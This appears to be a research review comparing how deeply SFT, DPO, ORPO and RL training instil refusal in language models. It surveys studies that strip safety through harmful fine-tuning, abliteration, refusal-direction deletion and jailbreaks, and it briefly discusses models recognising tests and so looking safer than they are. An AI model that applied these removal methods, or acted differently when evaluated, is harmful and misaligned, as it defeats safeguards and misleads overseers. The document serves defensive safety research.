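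In the distilled Llama, the first sentence often determined whether the model complied. For one harmful request, two openings with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same openings had similar effects on a Qwen model distilled from the same teacher. In gpt-oss-20b, the outcome developed gradually during the reasoning. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that a distilled model may imitate the form of deliberation without its full function.

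They note that the models' different sizes could also explain the contrast. Safety training is an even larger confound, since the distilled Llama has no documented safety training of its own. A model trained to imitate policy-based reasoning, such as STAR-1's, would have been a fairer comparison.

Although the decision to refuse forms gradually in these models, someone with access to their activations can still disable refusal easily. When Yamaguchi and colleagues deleted a refusal direction taken from the reasoning, the share of test prompts that gpt-oss-20b refused fell from 93.4% to 3.5%. On 24 prompts that every model had refused, the average compliance score after the deletion was 0.52 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.89 for the distilled Llama. The deletion also lowered most of the models' scores on mathematics, science and general reasoning, typically by 5% to 30% in relative terms. Refusal in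 these models is more entangled with other abilities than it is in ordinary chat models.

### Changing the structure on purpose

Changing a model's internals and making it safer is better evidence that internal structure matters than comparing finished models. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier to predict refusal from a model's activations and applied it to each token of the reasoning. In poorly aligned reasoning models, the predicted probability of refusal stayed high during the reasoning and dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer, while well-aligned models showed little or no drop. The researchers traced the drop to a small set of attention heads. Disabling about 3% of heads, chosen using this analysis, brought the attack success rate below 10%.

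The models in that study include both RL-trained and distilled ones, and the drop varied with how well aligned a model was, so the result doesn't point to either training method in particular. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) identified other heads with the opposite effect, which attend to an empty reasoning section and support refusal. These heads may help explain why Jiang and colleagues' models became so much safer when their reasoning was left empty.

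*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) uses training to build redundancy into refusal. It finds the directions a model uses to refuse, disables them all, and trains the model to refuse without them, while including harmless examples so that the model doesn't refuse everything. Comparing this method with ordinary SFT on the same base model and data could show whether redundancy makes refusals harder to remove by fine-tuning. The comparison would also need larger models, since Nguyen and colleagues used only models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. They note that studies of whether such internal mechanisms stay the same with scale have stopped at about 2.8 billion parameters, with mixed results.

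## Does the way safety is removed change which method looks deepest?

The way safety is removed can change which method looks deepest, and in some experiments it reverses the ranking. Researchers usually measure depth by trying to remove safety, which they can do with SFT, preference optimization, RL or direct edits to a model's activations. A model that withstands one of these may lose nearly all its refusals under another. Few studies vary both the training that taught the safety and the training that removes it, so most rankings have been shown for only one kind of removal.

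### One model, several ways to undo it

In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four safety-trained chat models on 390 harmful questions, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. SFT trained the models to imitate the harmful answers, while DPO and ORPO trained them to prefer those answers to the refusals. The researchers ran SFT on all the weights and also used four supervised methods that share the same loss but train different small sets of added weights. The best known of these four is LoRA, which keeps the original weights frozen. The table shows how often the models then gave unsafe answers to 1,900 other harmful questions.

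| Model | Before | SFT, LoRA | SFT, all weights | DPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.1% | 73.6% | 73.7% | 41.5% | 75.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 53.1% | 78.1% | 79.2% | 59.6% | 77.4% |
| GLM-4 9B | 24.8% | 75.4% | 80.1% | 42.7% | 69.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.2% | 8.9% | 51.3% | 22.6% | 79.6% |

After SFT with LoRA, Gemma 2 is by far the safest of the four models, but after ORPO it is the least safe. ORPO is the strongest method overall only because of Gemma 2. Without that model, the averages are 77.7% for SFT on all weights, 75.7% for SFT with LoRA and 74.1% for ORPO.

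Zhang, Li and colleagues attribute the gap between ORPO and DPO to their losses. DPO has the same weakness here as when it teaches refusals. It can widen its margin just by making the refusal less likely, whereas ORPO's SFT term makes the harmful answer more likely. The two methods used the same learning rate, so comparing them is fair in that respect, but the supervised methods with added weights used a rate nearly seven times as high.

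The developers' training methods don't explain why Gemma 2 resisted SFT. Gemma 2 had been through RLHF, but so had GLM-4, which lost its safety easily. The researchers suspect that the models' safety data differed, but the developers have not released that data.

The ranking may even depend on how many weights later training can change. Guo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 10,000 extra safety examples, which left it safer than the original after all the weights were fine-tuned on 100 ordinary examples. When the fine-tuning used LoRA instead, the extra training appeared to make the model more fragile, with an ASR of 11.0% against 2.4% for the original. After 5,000 ordinary examples with LoRA, the version with extra training was again safer (31.2% against 44.8%). Qwen2.5 showed the opposite pattern. The version with extra training was less safe after fine-tuning of all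 the weights, slightly safer after 100 examples with LoRA (2.5% against 4.5%), and less safe again after 5,000 (16.7% against 9.1%).

### Restoring safety is a different task

When Zhang, Li and colleagues retrained the unsafe versions of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 on preference data about safety, DPO generally restored safety best, although a different method had been best at removing it. DPO did less well on Llama models that LoRA or its close relative QLoRA had made unsafe, and it lowered Llama's general ability.

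The training data may explain why DPO and ORPO swapped rankings. The harmful training set pairs an explicit harmful answer with a stock refusal, so the harmful answer is a clear target for imitation. In the safety data, the preferred answer only has to be less harmful than the rejected one. ORPO's SFT term trains the model to imitate that answer even if it is mediocre, while DPO trains it only on the difference between the two. ORPO's effectiveness at removing refusals is therefore not evidence that the refusals it teaches are deep.

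The researchers also used ORPO to make Llama unsafe and then safe again, repeating the cycle five times. Both kinds of training became less effective over the rounds, and the model's general ability declined modestly. So how easily a model loses its safety can depend on its earlier fine-tuning as well as the last method that taught it to refuse.

### Ordinary fine-tuning

Most developers who weaken a model's safety are only trying to teach it a new task. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, compared six objectives for this kind of training:

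- SFT
- DPO
- ORPO
- SFT with a KL penalty
- conditional fine-tuning, which adds a control token to each prompt
- inoculation prompting, which explicitly asks for bad behavior in some training prompts so that the model associates it with the request

One study fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and four other chat models with LoRA, then tested them with five jailbreaks. After 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training, robustness differed little between training objectives, so a test that stopped there would have missed the difference that appeared at 200,000 to 400,000 tokens. By then, models trained with SFT and DPO had lost the most robustness, and those trained with ORPO and KL regularization had lost the least.

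The evidence is stronger for ORPO than for the KL penalty. Averaged over all training lengths and jailbreaks, Llama's ASR after training on mathematics was 6.8% with ORPO, 8.5% with SFT, 9.1% with DPO and 11.5% with the KL penalty. If SFT and KL-regularized training started out equally robust and SFT then lost more robustness, SFT should have the higher average of the two. On engineering, law and cybersecurity, all the averages are between 10.8% and 12.4%, too close to rank.

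ORPO's advantage on mathematics may also come partly from learning less. At 800,000 tokens, its ASR was 8.7% and its accuracy 60.0%, compared with 9.3% and 73.5% for inoculation prompting. ORPO also got some safety training that SFT didn't, because its preference pairs included unsafe answers as rejected examples. But DPO had such pairs too and did about as badly as SFT, so the pairs alone can't explain ORPO's result.

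RL on ordinary tasks seems to remove less safety than SFT does. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RL that rewarded correct answers in mathematics or coding. The share of harmful answers fell by an average of 3 percentage points after RL and rose by 25 points after SFT.

The RL average looks better partly because it includes base models, some of which became less harmful during training. A comparison that starts from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which was already safety-trained, is more informative. On harmful prompts from BeaverTails, this model gave harmful answers 9.9% of the time before further training and 15.7% after RL. Two SFT models built on it gave harmful answers 27.5% and 50.3% of the time. RL reduced safety here, but by much less than SFT did. The SFT models were public releases trained on different data, so the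 training objective may not explain the whole gap.

Cho and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why RL might preserve safety. Suppose a model can follow several lines of reasoning, each with a probability $s$ of being safe and a probability $g$ of earning the reward. For the ideal solution $\pi^*$ to RL with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, they prove that

$$\left|\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[s] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[s]\right| \leq \frac{\left|\text{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s, w)\right|}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w]}, \qquad w = e^{g/\beta}$$

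If safe reasoning succeeds as often as unsafe reasoning, the covariance is zero and safety stays the same. However, the theorem describes the ideal policy for each prompt separately, so it doesn't limit how training on one prompt affects the response to another. A real model uses the same weights for all prompts, so training on mathematics can change its response to a harmful request that never appeared in training.

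### Three routes to an unsafe model

Harmful RL has different effects. In *Different Paths to Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) made two chat models unsafe by SFT on harmful answers, by RL that rewarded harmful answers, and by abliteration, which permanently removes a refusal direction from a model's weights. All three methods led to almost full compliance. They then asked the models to consider whether a request was safe before answering it. The table gives harmfulness from 1 to 5 and accuracy on school mathematics.

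| Model and route | Harmfulness, direct request | Harmfulness, after reflection | Mathematics, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, SFT | 4.54 | 4.29 | 71.3% → 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RL | 4.99 | 1.53 | 71.3% → 69.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 4.83 | 4.78 | 84.6% → 0.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RL | 4.98 | 2.56 | 84.6% → 81.5% |

Reflection brought the RL-trained Qwen model close to the original's score of 1.04. The Llama model also improved a lot but remained fairly harmful. When Kabir and Tiganj asked the models to judge requests instead of answering them, both RL models recognized harm about as well as the originals. This fits what Khursheed and colleagues saw in character-trained models, which kept their rules after RL had trained them to break one.

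The SFT models' judgments of harm collapsed, along with most of their other abilities. The Llama model's coding score, for example, fell from 68.3% to zero. A model with such broad damage may fail to judge requests for reasons that have little to do with safety. Guo and colleagues used milder, benign SFT, and their models still showed signs of recognizing harm, so SFT does not inevitably remove that ability.

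The severity of the attack also matters in other comparisons. *Token Buncher* (2025) tested harmful SFT at three learning rates. High rates removed more safety but badly damaged general ability, while low rates did less of both. Harmful RL removed safety more effectively than harmful SFT and preserved general ability better. *Bait* (2026) reports that several other studies also found harmful RL more destructive. A method that looks deep because it withstands mild harmful SFT could therefore fail against harmful RL.

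Abliteration tests only safety that depends on a refusal direction. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trained models using probes, which are small classifiers that detect harmfulness in a model's activations. The resulting models seldom refused outright and tended instead to reinterpret a harmful request as a harmless one or to write disrupted text. Abliteration changed their harmfulness scores by only −0.03 to +0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas it raised the score of the standard Llama 3 8B Instruct from 0.09 to 0.76. But fine-tuning, even on benign data, still undid the probe-trained safety, so this safety looks deep when tested with abliteration and shallow when tested with fine-tuning.

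### Which combinations have researchers tested?

The table below groups studies by how the model learned safety (rows) and how later training or editing put that safety at risk (columns). The first six rows include only studies whose researchers applied that row's safety training themselves. Released models, which usually combine several methods, have their own row. A dash marks a combination that no study seems to have tested.

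| Safety training | Benign SFT | Benign preference training or RL | Harmful SFT | Harmful preference training or RL | Edited activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Guo and colleagues | Lu and colleagues | Qi and colleagues | — | — |
| DPO or ORPO | Guan and colleagues | — | — | Zhang, Li and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
| Online RL | — | — | Jagadeesh and colleagues | — | — |
| Reasoning-based training | — | Apollo Research and OpenAI | — | — | — |
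| Constitution or character | Seawell and colleagues | Seawell and colleagues | *Context Awareness* | Khursheed and colleagues | — |
| Safety text in pretraining | *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) | Lu and colleagues | *Beyond Safe Data* | — | — |
| Released models | Vennemeyer and colleagues | Cho and colleagues | Kabir and Tiganj | Kabir and Tiganj | Arditi and colleagues |

Half of the 30 cells in the first six rows are empty, and eight of those 15 are in the rows for online RL and reasoning-based training. These two methods produced the most robust refusals under distribution shift, so the depth of their safety under later training is the largest unknown. The one study in the online RL row used bad medical advice and did not measure refusals of harmful requests.

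The filled cells are hard to compare because the models, data and measures differ. In Guan and colleagues' test, for example, DPO models lost much of their protection after benign fine-tuning, but that test used two fixed jailbreaks, while Guo and colleagues used plain harmful requests. *Beyond Safe Data* reports that a model trained on safety reflections during pretraining kept a low ASR after harmful SFT, while the ASR of two comparison models rose above 75%. All three models had a few safety examples mixed into the harmful data, but only the reflection model also had its chat template changed to reduce forgetting.

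*TamperBench* (2026) attacks 21 open-weight models in several ways. For each attack, it searches for the settings that do the most harm without lowering a general-knowledge score by more than 10%. It reports both the worst result and the average over malicious attacks, which avoids judging a model by one weak or badly tuned attack. The results can't show whether SFT, DPO or RL produced the deepest safety, because these are released models and some have undisclosed safety training.

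### When refusal goes but knowledge stays

If a model stops refusing but still recognizes harm, its refusals were shallow, though they may be easy to restore. After Guo and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 5,000 ordinary examples, 50 safety examples were enough to restore refusals. Measuring only how much safety a model loses does not show whether the developer can easily recover its refusals or has to teach them again.

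Guo and colleagues looked for the surviving knowledge inside a Llama model that benign fine-tuning had made unsafe. They converted each layer's activations into scores for refusing and complying tokens. The refusal score still rose through the layers, but the compliance score rose higher. Copying the safe model's final-layer activations into the unsafe model restored 96.9% of the difference between the two scores. Such a high figure is unsurprising, because the final activations almost directly determine the next token.

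They also started the unsafe models' answers with a refusal phrase. This lowered ASR from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with 10,000 safety examples, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version with 256. But Qi and colleagues found that base models with no safety training also refuse when their answers begin this way. Much of the surviving knowledge may therefore come from pretraining, and if so, it is weak evidence of how deep the safety training goes.

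A relearning test could separate the two possible sources of quick recovery. Researchers would give the same few safety examples to a model that had lost its refusals and to a base model that had never learned them. If the first model learned to refuse much faster, some of its earlier safety training must have survived. If both learned equally fast, the quick recovery would show only that refusals are easy to teach.

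Surviving knowledge also protects people only if someone uses it. A company that runs its own model can add safety examples or a reminder to reflect, but a person who deliberately removes refusals from an open-weight model has no reason to do either.

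## What would make a comparison between methods fair?

A fair comparison would vary the training method and hold fixed everything else that affects safety. No published experiment seems to do this for SFT, DPO and online RL together. Ten kinds of difference cause most of the confounding, and a few of them can be only partly controlled, such as the data that the model generates during RL.

### Where training starts

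Many experiments start from a chat model that its developer has already trained to refuse harmful requests. The new training adds to this existing safety, which can hide differences between methods, and later fine-tuning weakens a mixture of the old and new safety. Kim and colleagues, who started from such a model, suggest also testing a model whose instruction tuning included no safety data.

Earlier post-training can raise or lower a model's harmfulness score after an attack. *TamperBench* applied the same attacks to base models and their post-trained versions, then scored the answers for harmfulness from 0 to 1. Averaged over malicious attacks, the post-trained Qwen3-4B scored 0.76 and its base version 0.84. In the Llama 3 family, the post-trained versions usually scored higher. They refused about as often as the base versions, but their harmful answers were better written, so the higher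 scores seem to reflect competence more than weaker refusals.

A fair comparison would start from a base model and run every attack on a copy with no safety training as a control. The pretraining data should be public, because Lu and colleagues found that text seen late in pretraining can change how much of its refusal behavior a model later loses.

### Whose answers, and how many

If the SFT model imitates a stronger, safer teacher while the RL model trains on its own answers, the comparison partly measures the effect of the teacher. The teacher may help SFT by supplying good answers that the student could never have produced, or it may put SFT at a disadvantage because the student learns little from text unlike its own, as Granite did from DeepSeek-style data.

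Training on unfamiliar text also does more damage to safety. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on two sets of about 14,600 ordinary questions. The model ended up much less prone to harmful responses when it trained on its own answers than when it trained on the answers that came with the datasets. To remove this confound, every method should use answers from the same starting model, and answers from an outside teacher should be tested in a separate condition.

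Even then, the data will not match, because online RL trains on new answers that the model generates as it changes. Nguyen and colleagues left RL out of their comparison for this reason. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) suggests a way to isolate the effect of fresh data. Its method repeatedly samples eight answers per question from the current model, keeps the correct ones that are short enough, and runs SFT on them. The researchers compared this with SFT on a fixed dataset, sampled and filtered in the same way, with the same total number of questions. They concluded that fresh data from the current model mattered more than the choice of objective. The task was solving mathematics problems concisely, so the conclusion may not extend to refusals.

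The number of answers per prompt matters too. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) used a mathematics dataset with an average of 23 correct solutions per problem. SFT on one solution per problem did worse than RL when the model had a single try, but SFT on all the solutions beat RL when the model had 8 or 32 tries and only one had to succeed. A fair comparison should therefore match the prompts, the number of answers per prompt and the judge that selects them. Researchers should also save the RL model's answers so that an SFT model can train on them.

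### Tuning effort and luck

Equal compute does not guarantee equal tuning. Kim and colleagues tried other setups for their SFT model and found that the result depended more on the learning rate than on the examples or the compute, but they did not report trying a rate below $10^{-4}$. Researchers should try the same number of settings for each method and choose among those settings by the same validation score.

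The settings of the later fine-tuning also affect the result. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on the riskiest of five subsets of an ordinary instruction dataset had an ASR of 13.9% at the lowest learning rate, far below its ASR at higher rates. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) found that harmfulness also varied with the batch size and the number of examples. The length of fine-tuning matters too, as in Vennemeyer and colleagues' comparison of objectives.

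*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) proposes choosing these settings by accuracy on the new task, as a developer would. In their experiments, safety generally fell during the first two passes over the data and then recovered, while accuracy was usually highest at the end. Stopping training early would therefore have overstated the damage to the model a developer would use. The rule suits benign fine-tuning but not attacks, because an attacker would choose the settings that do the most harm.

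Chance can reverse a ranking even when the settings are identical. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) retested RepNoise, a defense against harmful fine-tuning that pushes a model's activations on harmful text toward random noise. The original test always presented the attack data in the same order. When they shuffled the data and ran the attack five times, the worst run at two of the learning rates left the model about as harmful as one with no defense.

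TAR's developers used it to remove knowledge related to biological weapons, and they reported that two of three attacks completely failed to restore that knowledge. When the attacks were repeated five times, each of the three had at least one run that scored above 60% on multiple-choice questions where guessing gives 25%. Raising the learning rate more gradually at the start made the attack more reliable. In Qi, Panda and colleagues' summarization test, a gradual start instead preserved refusals, so it can help either the attacker or the defender.

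*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) gives an example of a reversed ranking. It compared RepNoise with another defense, BECON, under one attack with three random seeds. Lower scores indicate greater safety.

| Defense | First seed | Second seed | Third seed | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | 15.7 | 44.4 | 36.9 | 32.3 |
| BECON | 27.5 | 24.6 | 24.6 | 25.6 |

Comparing methods on a single training run each can pick the wrong winner. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) reports resilience scores of 72 and 81 for two runs of the same defense, and 82 for a rival method. Ordinary fine-tuning varies too. When Fraser and colleagues trained the same model on the same data with five seeds, its harmfulness score after four passes ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. Researchers should therefore repeat both the safety training and the attack, because if they repeat only the attack,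 they may mistake a lucky safety-training run for a typical one.

### Distance moved and over-refusal

Two methods can also move a model different distances from its starting point. Shenfeld and colleagues found that forgetting rises with KL divergence from the starting model, so a method may look more damaging simply because it moved the model further. Moving the model further could also make its refusals harder to undo.

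Forcing every model to the same KL divergence would hide a drawback of SFT, which can move a model further with no gain in safety, as in the earlier example of the canned refusal. It is better to save checkpoints throughout training and plot safety against KL divergence for each method. *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) describes a technique that could help separate the effect of distance from the effect of the training objective. It uses sampling to bring outside answers closer to what the model would write, then applies ordinary SFT.

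Over-refusal causes a similar problem, since a model that refuses more of everything will have a lower ASR. Kim and colleagues' safety-refusal curves account for this, but they only cover models before any later training. Researchers testing the effect of later fine-tuning should redraw the curve afterwards, since over-refusal can fall along with refusal of harmful requests, as it did in Guan and colleagues' DPO models.

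A model can also look safe because it no longer works properly. Qi, Wei and colleagues found that the later version of the TAR model often wrote nonsense in reply to harmless biology questions, and its accuracy on school mathematics was 4.8%, compared with 74.4% without TAR. The model also became less safe in other areas, giving harmful answers to 18.8% of HEx-PHI requests instead of 4.3%. Testing general ability and responses to unrelated harmful requests would expose both problems.

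### Attacks and judges

An attack that works better on one kind of model can decide the ranking, as GCG and PAIR did with Kim and colleagues' SFT and RL models. Defenses designed against fine-tuning may also be weak against other attacks. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested models with such defenses against well-known attacks that need no fine-tuning, and ASR rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. In *TamperBench*, the attack that was most often the most damaging was the worst for only 14 of 21 models, so using it alone would have understated the worst case for the other seven.

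The strength of the attack matters as much as its type. Against a weak attack, a defense called Booster, with tuned settings, lowered Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Under a full-strength attack, every version of the defenses in that test left the score at 0.82 or higher. A fair comparison should therefore use several kinds of attack, search for the most damaging settings on each model separately, and give every search the same budget. *TamperBench* gives each search 40 trials. It also limits how much ability the model can lose, which matters because Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell from 59% to 18% when the search ignored ability.

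If the test judge resembles the training reward, the comparison will favor RL. This may have happened with Jia and colleagues' AttaQ scores. Kim and colleagues avoided this overlap by scoring the attacks with HarmBench's classifier.

Independent judges can still be wrong. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on multiple-choice science questions, after which it often answered harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard classified many of these meaningless answers as unsafe and put the model's harmful rate at 48.7%, up from 27.0%. Results also depend on the choice of test questions. After training on school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored as safer than before on one benchmark and less safe on another. Researchers should use at least two judges that played no part in training, have people check a sample, and report incoherent answers separately.

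### Awareness of tests, and model size

If one training method makes models better at recognizing tests, the safety it produces will seem to generalize further than it does. RL might have this effect, since mentions of being tested rose sharply in the OpenAI run without safety training. There was no matched SFT run, so it is unclear whether SFT would have caused the same rise.

Evaluators can partly correct for models recognizing tests by mixing in prompts from real use and counting how often each model mentions being tested. In models that reason, they can also edit those remarks out of the reasoning, as Apollo Research and OpenAI did with o3.

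These comparisons rely on small models to limit compute, and the results may not hold for larger ones. TARS has 1.5 billion parameters, and most of the fine-tuning experiments used models with 7 to 9 billion. *TamperBench* ran a few preliminary tests on larger models. After harmful fine-tuning with LoRA, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 for harmfulness and the 8B version 0.81, while Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93 and its 8B version 0.83. The larger models were therefore no harder to make unsafe, but these tests do not show whether SFT, DPO and RL would rank in the same order at larger sizes.

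The ranking of methods might change with model size. Hou and colleagues cite work in which RL's advantage over SFT on reasoning tasks depended on model size. The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* notes that its author knew of no rigorous study of how resistance to fine-tuning changes with scale. Testing the same methods at two or three sizes in one model family would show whether the ranking is stable, even if the absolute rates change.

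### Four measures, two winners

Suppose fine-tuning raises model A's ASR from 5% to 45% and model B's from 25% to 50%. A is safer at the end, but B lost less. Measurements during the fine-tuning might look like this:

| Model | Start | 50 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps | 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 30% | 42% | 44% | 45% |
| B | 25% | 27% | 30% | 38% | 50% |

Assuming that ASR changes evenly between measurements, A reaches 40% after about 90 steps and B after about 230. B looks deeper by this measure. With a threshold of 48%, however, B reaches it after about 370 steps and A never does. The appropriate measure depends on the question:

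| Question | Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| How unsafe is the model after this training? | Final ASR | 45% | 50% |
| How much safety did the training remove? | Rise in ASR | 40 points | 25 points |
| How much training does an attacker need? | Steps to 40% | about 90 | about 230 |
| How unsafe is it on average over the run? | Mean ASR | 39.7% | 37.3% |

A company deciding whether to release a fine-tuned model needs the final ASR. A researcher studying whether a method makes safety persist needs both the rise in ASR and the starting ASR, because a safer model's ASR has more room to rise. The number of steps helps estimate an attacker's effort, but only if the learning rate and batch size are the same. The mean ASR is useful when nobody knows how long the later training will last. Researchers should choose the main measure and any threshold before they see the results.

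A's lead at the end could also be chance. If each model answered a separate set of 400 harmful requests, the standard error of the 5-point gap would be about 3.5 points, without counting variation between training runs.

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, include general ability in a measure of the whole run, which they call the tamper resistance integral:

$$\text{TRI} = \int_0^T \text{Safety}(t) \cdot \text{Capability}(t)\, dt$$

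Here $t$ is the number of fine-tuning steps and $T$ is the length of the run. Safety is the error rate on questions about hazardous biology, and capability is the average accuracy on three general benchmarks. Multiplying them at each step prevents a model from scoring well just because it has stopped working. A Llama model with TAR scored 0.92 for safety over the run but only 0.14 for capability, and it came last of eleven models. But a more capable model can get a higher TRI without resisting fine-tuning any better, so the separate safety and capability curves are still necessary.

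### An experiment that could settle most of the dispute

The main dispute is whether reinforcement itself makes refusals deeper, or whether the answers it produces would work just as well as SFT data. An experiment could start from Olmo 3 7B before midtraining, because midtraining adds examples of an assistant's answers. Every copy of the model would get the same brief SFT on harmless instructions and a few hundred refusals, so that RL has some refusals to reward. Researchers can produce these refusals without an outside teacher by supplying the opening words of a refusal and letting the base model continue, since Qi, Panda and colleagues found that base models usually complete such openings safely.

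The copies would then follow six different paths:

- GRPO, with rewards for safe answers to harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones
- SFT on answers from the finished GRPO model
- Repeated SFT on the current model's own best answers
- DPO on pairs of the starting model's answers, ranked by the GRPO reward
- SFT on a stronger outside model's answers
- SFT on harmless prompts only, as a control

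All the safety-trained models would use the same 10,000 prompts, half of them harmful, with eight answers per prompt in each pass over the data. Each method would get the same number of tuning trials, and the researchers would pick checkpoints with about 5% over-refusal. They would report the compute for sampling as well as training, because RL uses much more of it for sampling. They would run each training path three times, giving 18 models, and record KL divergence from the starting model throughout.

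The tests would cover prefilling, several jailbreaks adapted to each model, and four kinds of later training: benign SFT, benign RL, harmful SFT and harmful RL. These would fill several gaps in the grid of teaching and removal methods. For each path and each kind of later training, the researchers would search 40 settings on one model to select the attack, then repeat it with five seeds on all three models, for a total of 960 search runs and 360 final runs. Two judges unrelated to the reward would score safety at regular intervals, alongside tests of over-refusal and general ability. The main measure would be the rise in ASR, and the control's ASR would show the level at which a model has lost everything its safety training added.

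If the GRPO model and the SFT model trained on its answers lost equal amounts of safety, the answers would explain RL's advantage. If GRPO kept more safety than that SFT model but no more than repeated SFT, the benefit would come from training on fresh answers. If GRPO kept more than both, that would suggest that penalizing bad answers also helps. The researchers could then repeat the most informative pair of methods with written reasoning and on the 32B model. If the methods ranked differently after harmful SFT than after harmful RL, no single ranking by depth would be possible.
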